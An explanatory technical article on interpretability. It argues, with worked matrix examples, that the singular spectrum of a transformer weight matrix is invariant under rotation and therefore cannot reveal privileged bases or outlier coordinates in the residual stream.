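# Why the singular values of a single weight matrix cannot show a privileged basis in the transformer residual stream

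## The residual stream, its weight matrices and the singular value decomposition

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Training stores what the network learns in a large set of weight matrices, which researchers often study without running the model. A common tool is the singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix into independent directions and gives each one a strength. The list of strengths, called the singular spectrum, stays the same under any rotation of the coordinate axes, so on its own it cannot show that trained transformers treat some coordinates very differently from others.

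### The residual stream and the matrices around it

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of *d* numbers, where *d* is 768 in BERT-base and 4,096 in LLaMA-2-7B. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, and layers pass information to each other only through it.

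A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens: each of its heads computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector, and the match between one token's query and another token's key decides how much of the second token's value reaches the first. The MLP block (a small feedforward network) then works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by an input matrix, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by an output matrix. If vectors are columns, so that a matrix acts as *y = Wx*, the shapes are these:

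| Matrix | Shape | Role | Residual coordinates correspond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value (per head) | *d*_head × *d* | reading | columns |
| Attention output (per head) | *d* × *d*_head | writing | rows |
| MLP input | *d*_mlp × *d* | reading | columns |
| MLP output | *d* × *d*_mlp | writing | rows |

Llama-style models have two MLP input matrices, "gate" and "up", and call the output matrix the down-projection.

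A normalization step sits between the stream and a matrix that reads from it. The original transformer normalized the stream itself after each addition. The current standard, according to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), is pre-norm, $y = x + f(\mathrm{LN}(x))$, in which each block normalizes its own copy of the input and not the stream itself. One more normalization follows the last layer. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) reports that some recent open models, including Olmo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, also normalize a block's output before adding it to the stream.

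LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the *d* coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned number and adds a learned offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the mean and the offset and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}$$

The gain γ is a vector with one multiplier per coordinate. Since $W(\gamma \odot x) = (W\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma))\,x$, an analyst can multiply column *j* of the reading matrix by γ_j and drop the gain from the normalization. This step, called folding, leaves the model's output unchanged, but *W* and *W* diag(γ) generally have different singular values, so a reported spectrum is hard to interpret without knowing which matrix it came from.

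### The singular value decomposition

A square matrix *R* is orthogonal if $R^\top R = I$. Its columns then have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and multiplying vectors by *R* preserves their lengths and the angles between them. *R* is therefore a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection.

The SVD writes any matrix as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, with *U* and *V* orthogonal and Σ zero except for non-negative numbers σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal. The same thing as a sum is easier to read:

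$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top$$

Multiplying a vector *x* by *W* scales the component of *x* along each v_i by σ_i, places the result along u_i, and sums over *i*. *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* calls the v_i input directions and the u_i output directions. The directions in the residual stream are the v_i for a reading matrix and the u_i for a writing matrix.

A 2×2 case fits on a few lines. Take

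$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -1 & -3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 6 \\ 6 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The squared singular values are the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, here 16 and 4, so σ₁ = 4 and σ₂ = 2. The eigenvectors are v₁ = (1, 1)/√2 and v₂ = (1, −1)/√2. Multiplying out, *W*v₁ = 4·(1, −1)/√2 and *W*v₂ = 2·(1, 1)/√2, which gives u₁ = (1, −1)/√2 and u₂ = (1, 1)/√2. The matrix is therefore the sum of two simple pieces:

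$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ -1 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first piece reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, −1) with strength 4. The second reads along (1, −1) and writes along (1, 1) with strength 2. In any matrix, the squares of the singular values have the same sum as the squares of the entries, and here that sum is 20. The singular spectrum of *W* is the list (4, 2), which leaves out the two read directions and the two write directions.

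### The bulk and its edge

Before training, the entries of a weight matrix are independent random numbers, and the singular values of a large matrix of this kind fill a continuous range, the bulk. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives its shape. For an *m* × *n* matrix with *m* ≤ *n*, mean zero and entries of standard deviation *s*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, state the two ends of the range as

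$$\nu_\pm = s\sqrt{n}\,\left(1 \pm \sqrt{m/n}\right)$$

For a square *d* × *d* matrix, the bulk of the singular values runs from 0 to 2*s*√*d*, which is 2.56 when *d* = 4,096 and *s* = 0.02. The squared singular values have the same sum as the squared entries, about *s*²*d*², so the root-mean-square singular value is about *s*√*d* and the largest is about twice that. Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, states the exact limit, known as the Bai–Yin law. For independent standard normal entries, the largest singular value divided by 2√*d* tends to 1 as *d* grows.

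A singular value clearly above the edge of the bulk is thus very unlikely in a matrix of independent entries, and since the weight matrix started out as one, analysts attribute the excess to training. *Structure and Redundancy in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a low-rank signal on top of noise produces a separate outlier only once it is strong enough; a weaker signal stays inside the bulk. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) points out that, in the random baseline, the singular vectors of the bulk spread over many coordinates.

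Direct evidence also supports this reading. Staats and colleagues compared the right singular vectors of weight matrices in BERT, Pythia and Llama with the main directions of variation in the activations entering those matrices. In an MLP input matrix of BERT, the vectors whose singular values fell outside the Marchenko–Pastur range overlapped strongly with those directions (above 0.5, in a space of 768 dimensions), and the overlap was considerably lower for vectors with singular values inside the range. In an attention-output matrix of Pythia, all the singular values fell inside the range and there was almost no overlap.

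The position of the edge depends on the estimate of *s*, which can be wrong. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 1,519 outlier singular values in each 4,096 × 4,096 query matrix of LLaMA-2-7B. It estimates the noise variance as the median squared singular value divided by 1 + γ, where γ is the ratio of the longer side to the shorter. For a square matrix of pure noise, the median squared singular value is about 0.65 *s*²*d*, so this estimate is about a third of the true noise variance. Using it in the standard formula lowers the edge from 2*s*√*d* to about 1.14*s*√*d*, and some 1,290 of the 4,096 singular values of pure noise would then count as outliers. Most of the 1,519 may therefore be noise. Dewage and colleagues treat the split as a diagnostic and not as proof that everything below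 the threshold is noise, and this calculation suggests similar caution about treating everything above it as learned structure.

### Privileged bases

A basis is a choice of coordinate axes. In the architectural sense of Elhage and colleagues, a basis is privileged when something in the model's design encourages features to line up with the axes. The standard example is the nonlinear function inside the MLP, whose effect depends on the axes. ReLU, for instance, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it sends (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No such function acts on the residual stream between a writing matrix and a reading matrix, so by this definition the residual stream has no privileged basis.

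Most of the recent literature uses the term more broadly, for any set of axes whose statistics or role differ systematically from those of randomly rotated axes. That broader sense covers three separate facts, which writers often merge:

- An operation depends on coordinates if rotating its input and undoing the rotation afterwards changes the result. ReLU does, and so does a gain with unequal entries. RMSNorm without a gain does not.
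- Training depends on coordinates if the update rule does. Plain gradient descent does not prefer any axes by itself. Adam, the usual optimizer family for transformers, rescales the step for each weight by that weight's own gradient history, and this ties it to the axes in which the weights happen to be stored.
- Statistics differ between coordinates if, in the finished model, some coordinates carry much larger activations or weights than others. This is a matter of measurement, whatever the cause.

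In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) trained transformers whose normalization had no trainable gain, and a few coordinates still grew far larger than the rest. These coordinates were more extreme than with any other normalization they compared. Experiments at Anthropic in 2023 suggested that the optimizer was the cause instead, but did not prove it.

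### Kurtosis

A single number can test whether coordinates look like randomly chosen ones. The kurtosis of a vector *x* with *d* coordinates and mean x̄ is

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j-\bar x)^2\right)^2}$$

Fourth powers make it sensitive to a few large values. A Gaussian distribution has kurtosis 3; excess kurtosis subtracts that 3.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, argue that a stream with no privileged basis should also have a kurtosis κ of about 3. Suppose the model represents each feature *k* by a direction f_k, and the activation vector is the sum Σ a_k f_k, where a_k is the feature's activity. If nothing favors the axes, each f_k is a random direction. Drawing *d* independent Gaussian numbers and rescaling the vector to length 1 gives such a direction, and in high dimensions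 the rescaling factor hardly varies. Coordinate *j* of the activation is therefore approximately a weighted sum of independent Gaussians, which is itself Gaussian, with variance Σ a_k²/*d* for every *j*. The fourth moment of a Gaussian centered at zero is three times its squared variance, so κ ≈ 3.

A single large coordinate can raise the kurtosis far above 3. If 999 of 1,000 coordinates are standard Gaussian and the last is 20, the mean square is about 1.4, the mean fourth power is about 163, and the kurtosis is about 83. A kurtosis well above 3 shows that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule this out, because axis-aligned features with Gaussian activations would also give 3.

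He et al. define kurtosis differently. They compute each coordinate's root-mean-square activation over many tokens, then divide the mean fourth power of these *d* values by the square of their mean square, without subtracting the mean first. The result is 1 if all coordinates are equally large and can be at most *d*, so a value of 3 already means that the coordinates are unequal.

### Four kinds of outlier

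The word "outlier" covers four things in this literature. To keep them apart, start from a plain 4 × 4 reading matrix whose columns stand for residual coordinates:

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\1&-1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All its entries are ±1 and all four singular values are 2.

An **outlier entry** is one weight much larger than the rest:

$$E = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\1&-1&9&-1\\1&1&-1&-1\\1&-1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

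In a matrix this small, the 9 also inflates the norm of its row and column. The effect is slight at realistic widths. In a row of 4,096 entries of size 1, changing one to 9 raises the norm only from 64 to 64.6. Dewage and colleagues flag entries beyond four standard deviations, a threshold that about a thousand entries of a 4,096 × 4,096 Gaussian matrix would pass by chance. Extreme entries are much rarer than that. Ding (2026), in *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, found across 12 models that most entries in MLP matrices nearly keep the shape of their initial Gaussian distribution, while isolated weights in the tail depart from it. Single entries on which a model depends heavily are called "super weights", and most of them are in the MLP down-projection, according to *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026).

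A **band** is a whole row or column with an unusually large norm. Multiplying the third column of *H* by 5 makes one:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&5&1\\1&-1&5&-1\\1&1&-5&-1\\1&-1&-5&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

An **outlier coordinate** belongs to the residual stream and not to any one weight matrix. It usually shows first in the activations, here with one row per token and one column per coordinate:

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&20&1\\-1&1&19&-1\\1&1&21&-1 \end{pmatrix}$$

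Every transformer that *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined has a handful of coordinates one to two orders of magnitude above the median. Such a coordinate can also appear as a band in many matrices. In LLaMA-2-7B, Dewage and colleagues found coordinate 2533 as a band in the query matrices of all 32 layers. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that large down-projection weights feed extreme activations into coordinates 1415 and 2533 of the same model. These are usually called massive activations, and they occur mainly on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as a full stop. In *X*, one would look like a value of several hundred in the first row, with ordinary numbers below it.

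An **outlier singular value** lies above the edge of the bulk. It needs no large entry and no band:

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 3&3&3&-1\\3&1&3&-3\\3&3&1&-3\\-1&-3&-3&3 \end{pmatrix}$$

No entry of *S* exceeds 3 in absolute value, and every row and column has norm √28. *S* and *B* both have singular values 10, 2, 2 and 2, even though a single coordinate accounts for the whole effect in *B*.

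## What the singular values keep and what they discard

Multiplying the 4 × 4 matrix *B* by an orthogonal matrix on each side turns it into *S*, which has the same singular values but no band:

$$S = QBP, \qquad Q = \mathrm{diag}(1, 1, -1, 1), \qquad P = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1&-1&1&1\\-1&1&1&1\\1&1&1&-1\\1&1&-1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

*Q* only flips the sign of the third row. *P* mixes the four columns, which spreads the oversized third column over all of them. Any two matrices with the same shape and the same singular values can be turned into each other by multiplying by an orthogonal *Q* on the left and an orthogonal *P* on the right, and such a multiplication never changes the singular values.

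### The invariance and its converse

Let *W* be any *m* × *n* matrix with SVD $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, and let *Q* (*m* × *m*) and *P* (*n* × *n*) be orthogonal. Then

$$QWP = (QU)\,\Sigma\,(P^\top V)^\top$$

Let $W = U\Sigma V^\top$ be an SVD of $W$, and let $Q$ and $P$ be orthogonal matrices. Then $QWP = (QU)\Sigma(V^\top P)$. A product of orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, since $(QU)^\top(QU) = U^\top Q^\top Q U = I$. The right-hand side is therefore an SVD of $QWP$, so $QWP$ has the same singular values as $W$.

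For the converse, suppose that W₁ and W₂ have the same shape and the same singular values, so that $W_1 = U_1\Sigma V_1^\top$ and $W_2 = U_2\Sigma V_2^\top$. Solving the first equation for Σ and substituting it into the second gives

$$W_2 = (U_2U_1^\top)\,W_1\,(V_1V_2^\top)$$

and both brackets are orthogonal. Gordon (1970), in *A Unitary Relation Between a Matrix and Its Transpose*, proved both directions for square matrices. The argument carries over to rectangular ones unchanged.

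The singular values discard exactly what distinguishes *W* from *QWP*. *Orthogonal Invariance and Identifiability* (2013) states that any function with the same value on *W* and *QWP* for all orthogonal *Q* and *P* depends only on the singular values. So if a statistic of a weight matrix cannot be computed from its singular values, some rotation changes it.

The singular values discard most of a matrix's degrees of freedom. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries and 4,096 singular values. The other 16,773,120 degrees of freedom belong to the two orthogonal matrices *U* and *V*, which have *d*(*d* − 1)/2 each, where *d* = 4,096.

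The full SVD keeps all of this information, because multiplying the three factors restores *W*. The information is lost only when an analyst keeps Σ alone. Singular vectors change when the axes change. Netlib's *Equivalences* (2000) states that if *u* and *v* are singular vectors of *W*, then *Qu* and $P^\top v$ are singular vectors of *QWP*. For example, the top input direction of *B* is (0, 0, 1, 0), which lies along a single coordinate, and *P* turns it into the top input direction of *S*, ½(1, 1, 1, −1). An analyst who keeps *V* can therefore see the difference between *B* and *S*.

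### What survives a rotation

| Quantity | *B* | *S* | Depends only on the spectrum? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Frobenius norm | 10.6 | 10.6 | yes |
| Spectral norm | 10 | 10 | yes |
| Effective rank | 1.25 | 1.25 | yes |
| Largest entry | 5 | 3 | no |
| Column norms | 2, 2, 10, 2 | 5.3 each | no |
| Row norms | 5.3 each | 5.3 each | no |
| Kurtosis of the entries | 3.3 | 1.5 | no |

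The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals √(Σσ_i²). The spectral norm is the largest singular value, σ₁, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Effective rank has several definitions, and the table uses (Σσ_i²)²/Σσ_i⁴, which equals *k* when *k* singular values are equal and the rest are zero.

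*What Is a Unitarily Invariant Norm?* (2021) adds whole families of norms that rotations leave unchanged, among them the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) and the Ky Fan norms (the sum of the largest *k*). It also reports that, apart from constant multiples, the Frobenius norm is the only matrix norm that can be computed from the singular values alone and also from the absolute values of the entries alone. Every other norm computed from the absolute values of the entries therefore changes under some rotation.

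The row norms of *B* and *S* agree because multiplying on the right by an orthogonal matrix preserves the norm of every row. It generally changes the column norms, while multiplying on the left does the opposite. The columns of a reading matrix correspond to residual coordinates, so rotating the residual stream multiplies the matrix on the right. The rotation can remove a band in the columns, but each row, which belongs to one hidden neuron or one query coordinate, keeps its norm.

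Compression methods exploit the difference between what the singular values keep and what they discard. *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) looks for rotations that make a model's weights easier to approximate with structured matrices, which can help only if some rotations of a matrix are more compressible than others.

### Equal spectra at realistic width

Let e_i be the vector with a 1 in coordinate *i* and zeros elsewhere, and let *u* and *v* be vectors whose entries are all ±1/√*d*, half of them positive. Compare two matrices of rank one:

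$$\theta\, e_i e_j^\top \qquad \text{and} \qquad \theta\, u v^\top$$

Both matrices have a single non-zero singular value, θ. The first has one non-zero entry, of size θ, while every entry of the second has absolute value θ/*d*. When *d* = 4,096, the kurtosis of the entries is about 16.8 million for the first matrix and 1 for the second.

These matrices become more realistic once each sits on top of ordinary random weights. With θ = 4 and weights of standard deviation 0.02, the first adds a weight 200 standard deviations from zero. The second shifts every weight by about 0.001, a twentieth of a standard deviation, and no histogram of the weights would reveal it. The singular values still cannot separate the two. Let *N* be a matrix of independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and equal variance, and choose *Q* and *P* so that *Q*e_i = *u* and $e_j^\top P = v^\top$. Then

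$$Q\,(N + \theta e_i e_j^\top)\,P = QNP + \theta u v^\top$$

Rotating a Gaussian matrix of this kind does not change its distribution, so *QNP* has the same distribution as *N*. The singular values of the two noisy matrices therefore have exactly the same distribution, whether or not θ is large enough to produce a singular value outside the bulk.

The second pair is the identity matrix and a random orthogonal matrix *O*. Since $O^\top O = I$, every singular value of *O* is 1, as for the identity. But the identity keeps each coordinate separate, while *O* spreads it over the whole output. If a residual vector has the value 400 in one coordinate and zeros elsewhere, the identity returns the same vector, and *O* returns 4,096 numbers with a typical size of about 6. So a matrix whose singular values are all equal can still be perfectly aligned with the axes.

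When singular values repeat, as they do for the identity, their singular vectors are not unique. Any orthonormal basis can serve as the identity's input directions, provided that the output directions are the same vectors in the same order. An SVD routine could therefore correctly return singular vectors for the identity that are spread across many coordinates. Only the pairing of inputs with outputs, the product $UV^\top$, distinguishes the identity from *O*.

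The members of each pair differ in incoherence, the ratio of a matrix's largest entry to its root-mean-square entry. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) uses this measure in a method for storing a model's weights and activations in four bits. At *d* = 4,096, the incoherence is 4,096 for θe_i e_jᵀ and 1 for θuvᵀ. It is 64 for the identity and between 5 and 6 for a random orthogonal matrix. Rotation does not change the root-mean-square entry, which depends only on the Frobenius norm and the shape of the matrix, so the difference within each pair comes entirely from the largest entry.

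### Which axes a transformer fixes

The singular values stay the same for every *Q* and *P*, but rotating a transformer's weights can change what it computes, because three of its operations depend on the choice of coordinates.

The gain is one of them. Rotating the stream before applying the gain gives the same result as rotating it afterwards only if $Q^\top \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,Q = \mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$. For γ = (3, 1) and a rotation by 45 degrees,

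$$Q^\top \begin{pmatrix} 3&0\\0&1 \end{pmatrix} Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2&-1\\-1&2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which is not diagonal: in the rotated axes, the gain mixes coordinates instead of scaling each one separately. Only rotations that never mix coordinates with different gains pass the test. If all gains are equal, every rotation passes.

LayerNorm's mean subtraction is a weaker constraint. It multiplies the vector by $M = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where **1** is the vector of all ones. Since

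$$Q^\top M Q = I - \tfrac{1}{d}(Q^\top\mathbf{1})(Q^\top\mathbf{1})^\top$$

the subtraction commutes with *Q* whenever *Q* leaves **1** unchanged or reverses it. Mean subtraction thus singles out the all-ones direction, which has an equal share in every coordinate and favors none of them. It leaves plenty of room for mixing. Each row of the matrix *P* above sums to 1, so *P* maps **1** to itself and commutes with the mean subtraction, and it still dissolves the band in *B*.

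Elementwise nonlinearities fix their axes firmly, but these are the axes of the MLP's hidden neurons. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) works out which invertible matrices *A* can move through a nonlinear function, in the sense that applying *A* before the function equals applying some other matrix after it. For ReLU, the only such matrices reorder the neurons and multiply each one by a positive number. The residual stream escapes this constraint. Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, write an MLP block as $F(x) = W_\text{out}\,\sigma(W_\text{in}x)$ and replace *x* by *Qx*, $W_\text{in}$ by $W_\text{in}Q^\top$ and $W_\text{out}$ by $QW_\text{out}$:

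$$QW_\text{out}\,\sigma(W_\text{in}Q^\top Qx) = QF(x)$$

The rotation cancels before the nonlinearity and reappears after it, so *Q* never has to commute with σ.

Attention heads fall between these cases. In *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026), one rotation acts on the queries and keys of a block and another on its values. The match between a query and a key is a dot product, which does not change when the same rotation acts on both. But Llama models apply rotary position encoding to queries and keys. As Ashkboos and colleagues note for QuaRot, this encoding acts after the query and key matrices, so a rotation can no longer be merged into those matrices.

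| Coordinates | Changes that leave the model's output the same |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, after folding | any rotation, applied to all matrices that touch the stream |
| Values inside a head | any rotation, undone in the output matrix |
| Queries and keys inside a head | any shared rotation, if no rotary encoding intervenes |
| MLP hidden neurons with ReLU | reordering and positive rescaling |

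In an MLP input matrix, the residual stream basis can therefore be rotated freely, but the neuron basis cannot. The singular values do not depend on either basis, so they also discard information about individual neurons, whose axes are privileged by design.

### Folding

Folding removes the gain as an obstacle. What remains of RMSNorm is $N(x) = x/\mathrm{RMS}(x)$. An orthogonal matrix preserves length, so RMS(*Qx*) = RMS(*x*), and

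$$N(Qx) = \frac{Qx}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)} = Q\,N(x)$$

The proof works only if *Q* preserves lengths. Elhage and colleagues (2023), discussing privileged bases, allow any full-rank linear transformation of the residual stream. This is too broad when a normalization sits between the stream and the layers that read from it. *DOTResize* (2025), which merges similar neurons to make models narrower, must split its invertible transformations into an orthogonal factor and a remainder, because RMSNorm commutes only with the orthogonal factor. The transformations that commute with RMSNorm are therefore also the ones that leave the singular values of every weight matrix unchanged.

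LayerNorm requires one more step because it also subtracts the mean. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024), a method for shrinking trained models, moves the mean subtraction into the preceding writing matrices, so that $W_\text{out}$ becomes $MW_\text{out}$, and also applies it to the embedding. The vectors that reach LayerNorm then have mean zero, so LayerNorm reduces to RMSNorm.

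The matrices *H* and *B* show how much folding can change a spectrum, since

$$H\,\mathrm{diag}(1, 1, 5, 1) = B$$

The same layer can store *H* with a gain of 5 on the third coordinate, or *B* with no gain. The singular values are 2, 2, 2, 2 in the first case and 10, 2, 2, 2 in the second. Decomposing the stored matrix in the first case gives a flat spectrum and no band, because the gain on coordinate 3 is stored entirely in the normalization. In general, folding the gains into the matrix multiplies each singular value by a factor between the smallest and the largest absolute gain. Folding in the mean subtraction can also change the rank. If a *d* × *d*_mlp writing matrix $W_\text{out}$ has rank *d*, then $MW_\text{out}$ has rank *d* − 1, because none of its outputs has a component along **1**.

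Folded weights are better for studying what a layer computes, since the split between *W* and γ is arbitrary. Doubling a column of *W* and halving its gain leaves the layer's output unchanged. The comparison with random matrices is cleaner before folding, because folding in unequal gains gives the columns unequal variances, and the Marchenko–Pastur edge for entries of a single standard deviation no longer applies.

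Like folding, rescaling neurons can change a weight matrix's singular values without changing the network's function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes this rescaling. With ReLU, multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by 5 and dividing its output weights by 5 leaves the network's output the same. If the input matrix is *H*, this gives it an outlier singular value of 10. In Llama-style MLPs, the "up" matrix can be rescaled in the same way with any activation function, because its output enters the product linearly.

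Uniformly rescaling the residual stream can also leave the predictions almost unchanged. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), which introduced RMSNorm, uses the identity RMS(α*x*) = α RMS(*x*) to show that rescaling the input does not affect the normalized output. In a pre-norm model, one can therefore multiply the embedding and everything that the blocks write by 10. This makes all the singular values of the writing matrices ten times larger but preserves their ratios within each matrix. The predictions stay the same, apart from the effect of the tiny constant that implementations add to avoid division by zero.

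### Rotating a whole model

Combining these calculations gives the computational invariance theorem, which Ashkboos and colleagues proved for SliceGPT. Take a transformer with RMSNorm and fold its gains. For any orthogonal *Q*, make these replacements:

- the embedding $W_E$ becomes $QW_E$;
- every reading matrix *W* becomes $WQ^\top$;
- every writing matrix *W* becomes *QW*, and its bias *b* becomes *Qb*;
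- the final matrix $W_U$, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, becomes $W_UQ^\top$.

The new model computes the same function. The residual stream starts as *Qx* instead of *x*. Normalization gives *QN*(*x*), and a reading matrix turns this into $WQ^\top QN(x) = WN(x)$, so each block receives the same input as before. The block's output is now *Q* times its old output, so adding it to the stream gives *Q* times the old stream. This repeats at every layer until the unembedding matrix $W_UQ^\top$ cancels the last *Q*.

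Elhage and colleagues multiplied a random rotation into all the matrices of a model trained with a version of RMSNorm that has one shared gain. The test loss, about 3.02 nats before the rotation, rose slightly on average, but by far less than the difference between two random seeds. Rounding errors probably caused the increase.

SliceGPT uses the freedom to align the axes with the directions in which the activations vary most, then deletes the coordinates with the least variation. Ashkboos and colleagues used it to remove a quarter of the parameters of OPT 66B while keeping 99% of its accuracy on tasks without examples in the prompt. Deleting the rows or columns with the smallest norms in the original axes raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, into the thousands after a few deletions. They had planned to use one rotation for the whole network, but the main directions differed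 from block to block. SliceGPT therefore rotates each block separately and adds a matrix to the residual connection to translate between neighboring axes. QuaRot uses one random rotation for the whole network, which spreads every coordinate over all the others and so removes the outlier coordinates that make four-bit storage difficult.

Suppose a model has pronounced outlier coordinates, and we rotate its residual stream at random. By the theorem, the rotated model makes the same predictions and its folded weight matrices have the same singular values as before, but the outlier coordinates are gone. No statistic of the singular values can therefore detect outlier coordinates, even if it combines the spectra of all the matrices in the model.

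Multiplying weight matrices together does not reveal a privileged basis either. Elhage and colleagues (2021) defined "virtual weights" as the product of a later layer's reading matrix and an earlier layer's writing matrix, which describes how strongly the earlier layer feeds the later one. Rotating the residual stream by $Q$ turns this product into $W_\text{read}Q^\top QW_\text{write}$, which equals the original product because $Q^\top Q = I$. The product therefore shows how the two layers line up with each other, but not how either lines up with the coordinate axes.

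### Where the evidence about axes lies

Evidence about special axes has to come from quantities that depend on the stored coordinates, and most of these lie outside any single matrix. The gain is the most direct. In the layer that stores *H* with gains (1, 1, 5, 1), the gain of 5 is the only sign that coordinate 3 is special. But the gain can mislead if it is read without the matrix. If the third column of the stored matrix were five times shorter, the gain of 5 would only compensate for that, and the folded matrix would be *H*.

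Comparing matrices that share the same axes can show whether a band belongs to the residual stream or is a quirk of one layer. Dewage and colleagues found bands at coordinate 2533 in all 32 query matrices of LLaMA-2-7B, which is strong evidence that the bands belong to the stream. If each layer had one band at an independently random coordinate out of 4,096, the chance that all 32 would coincide would be about 1 in 10¹¹². The 32 spectra alone would show at most that each matrix has a strong direction, not that the direction is the same in every matrix.

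This comparison works within one model but not across models. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin (2026) trained 12-layer transformers that differed only in their random seed, then aligned them by the directions used to read out the next token. The directions that held concepts in the middle layers were still about 90 degrees apart between models, no closer than unrelated directions. Oskin also inserted fixed rotations into the stream before training, and 25 runs with 13 different rotations reached the same quality. The choice of directions seems to have little effect on performance, so if a model does favor its stored axes, something else must explain it.

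The optimizer is the leading candidate for the cause of the privileged basis, and the finished weights contain no record of which optimizer was used. A simplified relative of Adam moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. For the gradient (2, 1), the step is proportional to (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (1, 3)/√2, whose signs are again (1, 1), and rotating that step back gives (√2, 0). The step therefore depends on the choice of axes. Consistent with this, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reports that a small model trained with plain stochastic gradient descent instead of Adam had no privileged basis in its residual stream.

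Some modern optimizers do not depend on the stored axes in this way. *ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) describes several recent ones as Adam-like rules that act in rotated coordinates, with the rotation computed from the gradient. An idealized version of one of them, Muon, replaces the gradient $G = U\Sigma V^\top$ with a multiple of $UV^\top$. If the gradient changes to $QGP$, where $Q$ and $P$ are orthogonal, the step changes to the same multiple of $QUV^\top P$, so the rule has no preferred axes on either side of the matrix.

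## The case for analysis that ignores the coordinate axes

Suppose one analyst studies a transformer with folded gains, and another studies a rotated copy that makes the same predictions. If they get different values for some statistic, the difference must come from the axes in which each copy stores its vectors. A description that changes under rotation therefore mixes facts about the function the model computes with facts about how it stores its vectors. On this view, the singular values have the merit of staying the same under rotation.

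A hidden neuron's number has no meaning, because reordering the neurons doesn't change the network's function. The residual coordinates are even more arbitrary, because a rotation can mix them as well as reorder them without changing that function.

An analyst who accepts this argument can still use singular vectors. The output matrix $W_U$ rotates with the stream, so a direction's scores for the vocabulary tokens do not change, and neither does its overlap with any other direction in the stream. Most work in this tradition relies on such comparisons, which keep much more information than the singular values and still do not depend on the axes.

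### Singular vectors read as words

In 2022, Millidge and Black applied this idea to GPT-2. They decomposed the MLP input and output matrices and, for each attention head, the product of the value and output matrices, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given vector. They multiplied each singular vector by GPT-2's unembedding matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens. In one late head of GPT-2 medium, the top tokens for one direction were about writing, those for another were about social media, and those for others were about recordings. Random Gaussian matrices gave no such clusters.

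Millidge and Black judged about 70–80% of the top 50 directions in the later layers to be interpretable. For a more systematic count, they labeled 960 directions by hand, 40 from each of the 24 MLP input matrices in GPT-2 medium, and accepted a direction if roughly three quarters of its top tokens shared a meaning. Most directions in the first few layers failed, and the share accepted rose with depth. They also had GPT-3 label the first 30 directions of every MLP matrix in three sizes of GPT-2, and again 70–80% were interpretable. In the hand labels, the first direction usually failed, the next ones did best and later ones did worse, but GPT-3's labels showed no decline over the first 30. Millidge and Black warn that GPT-3 tended to invent meanings, so the percentages are rough.

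The top direction was usually the least informative, with the most frequent tokens in the language at one end and the least frequent at the other. Brown reports something similar for VGG-16, an image-recognition network, whose top direction tended to respond to a fur-like texture common to many classes. The largest singular value may correspond to what most inputs have in common, although an outlier coordinate could also produce such a direction.

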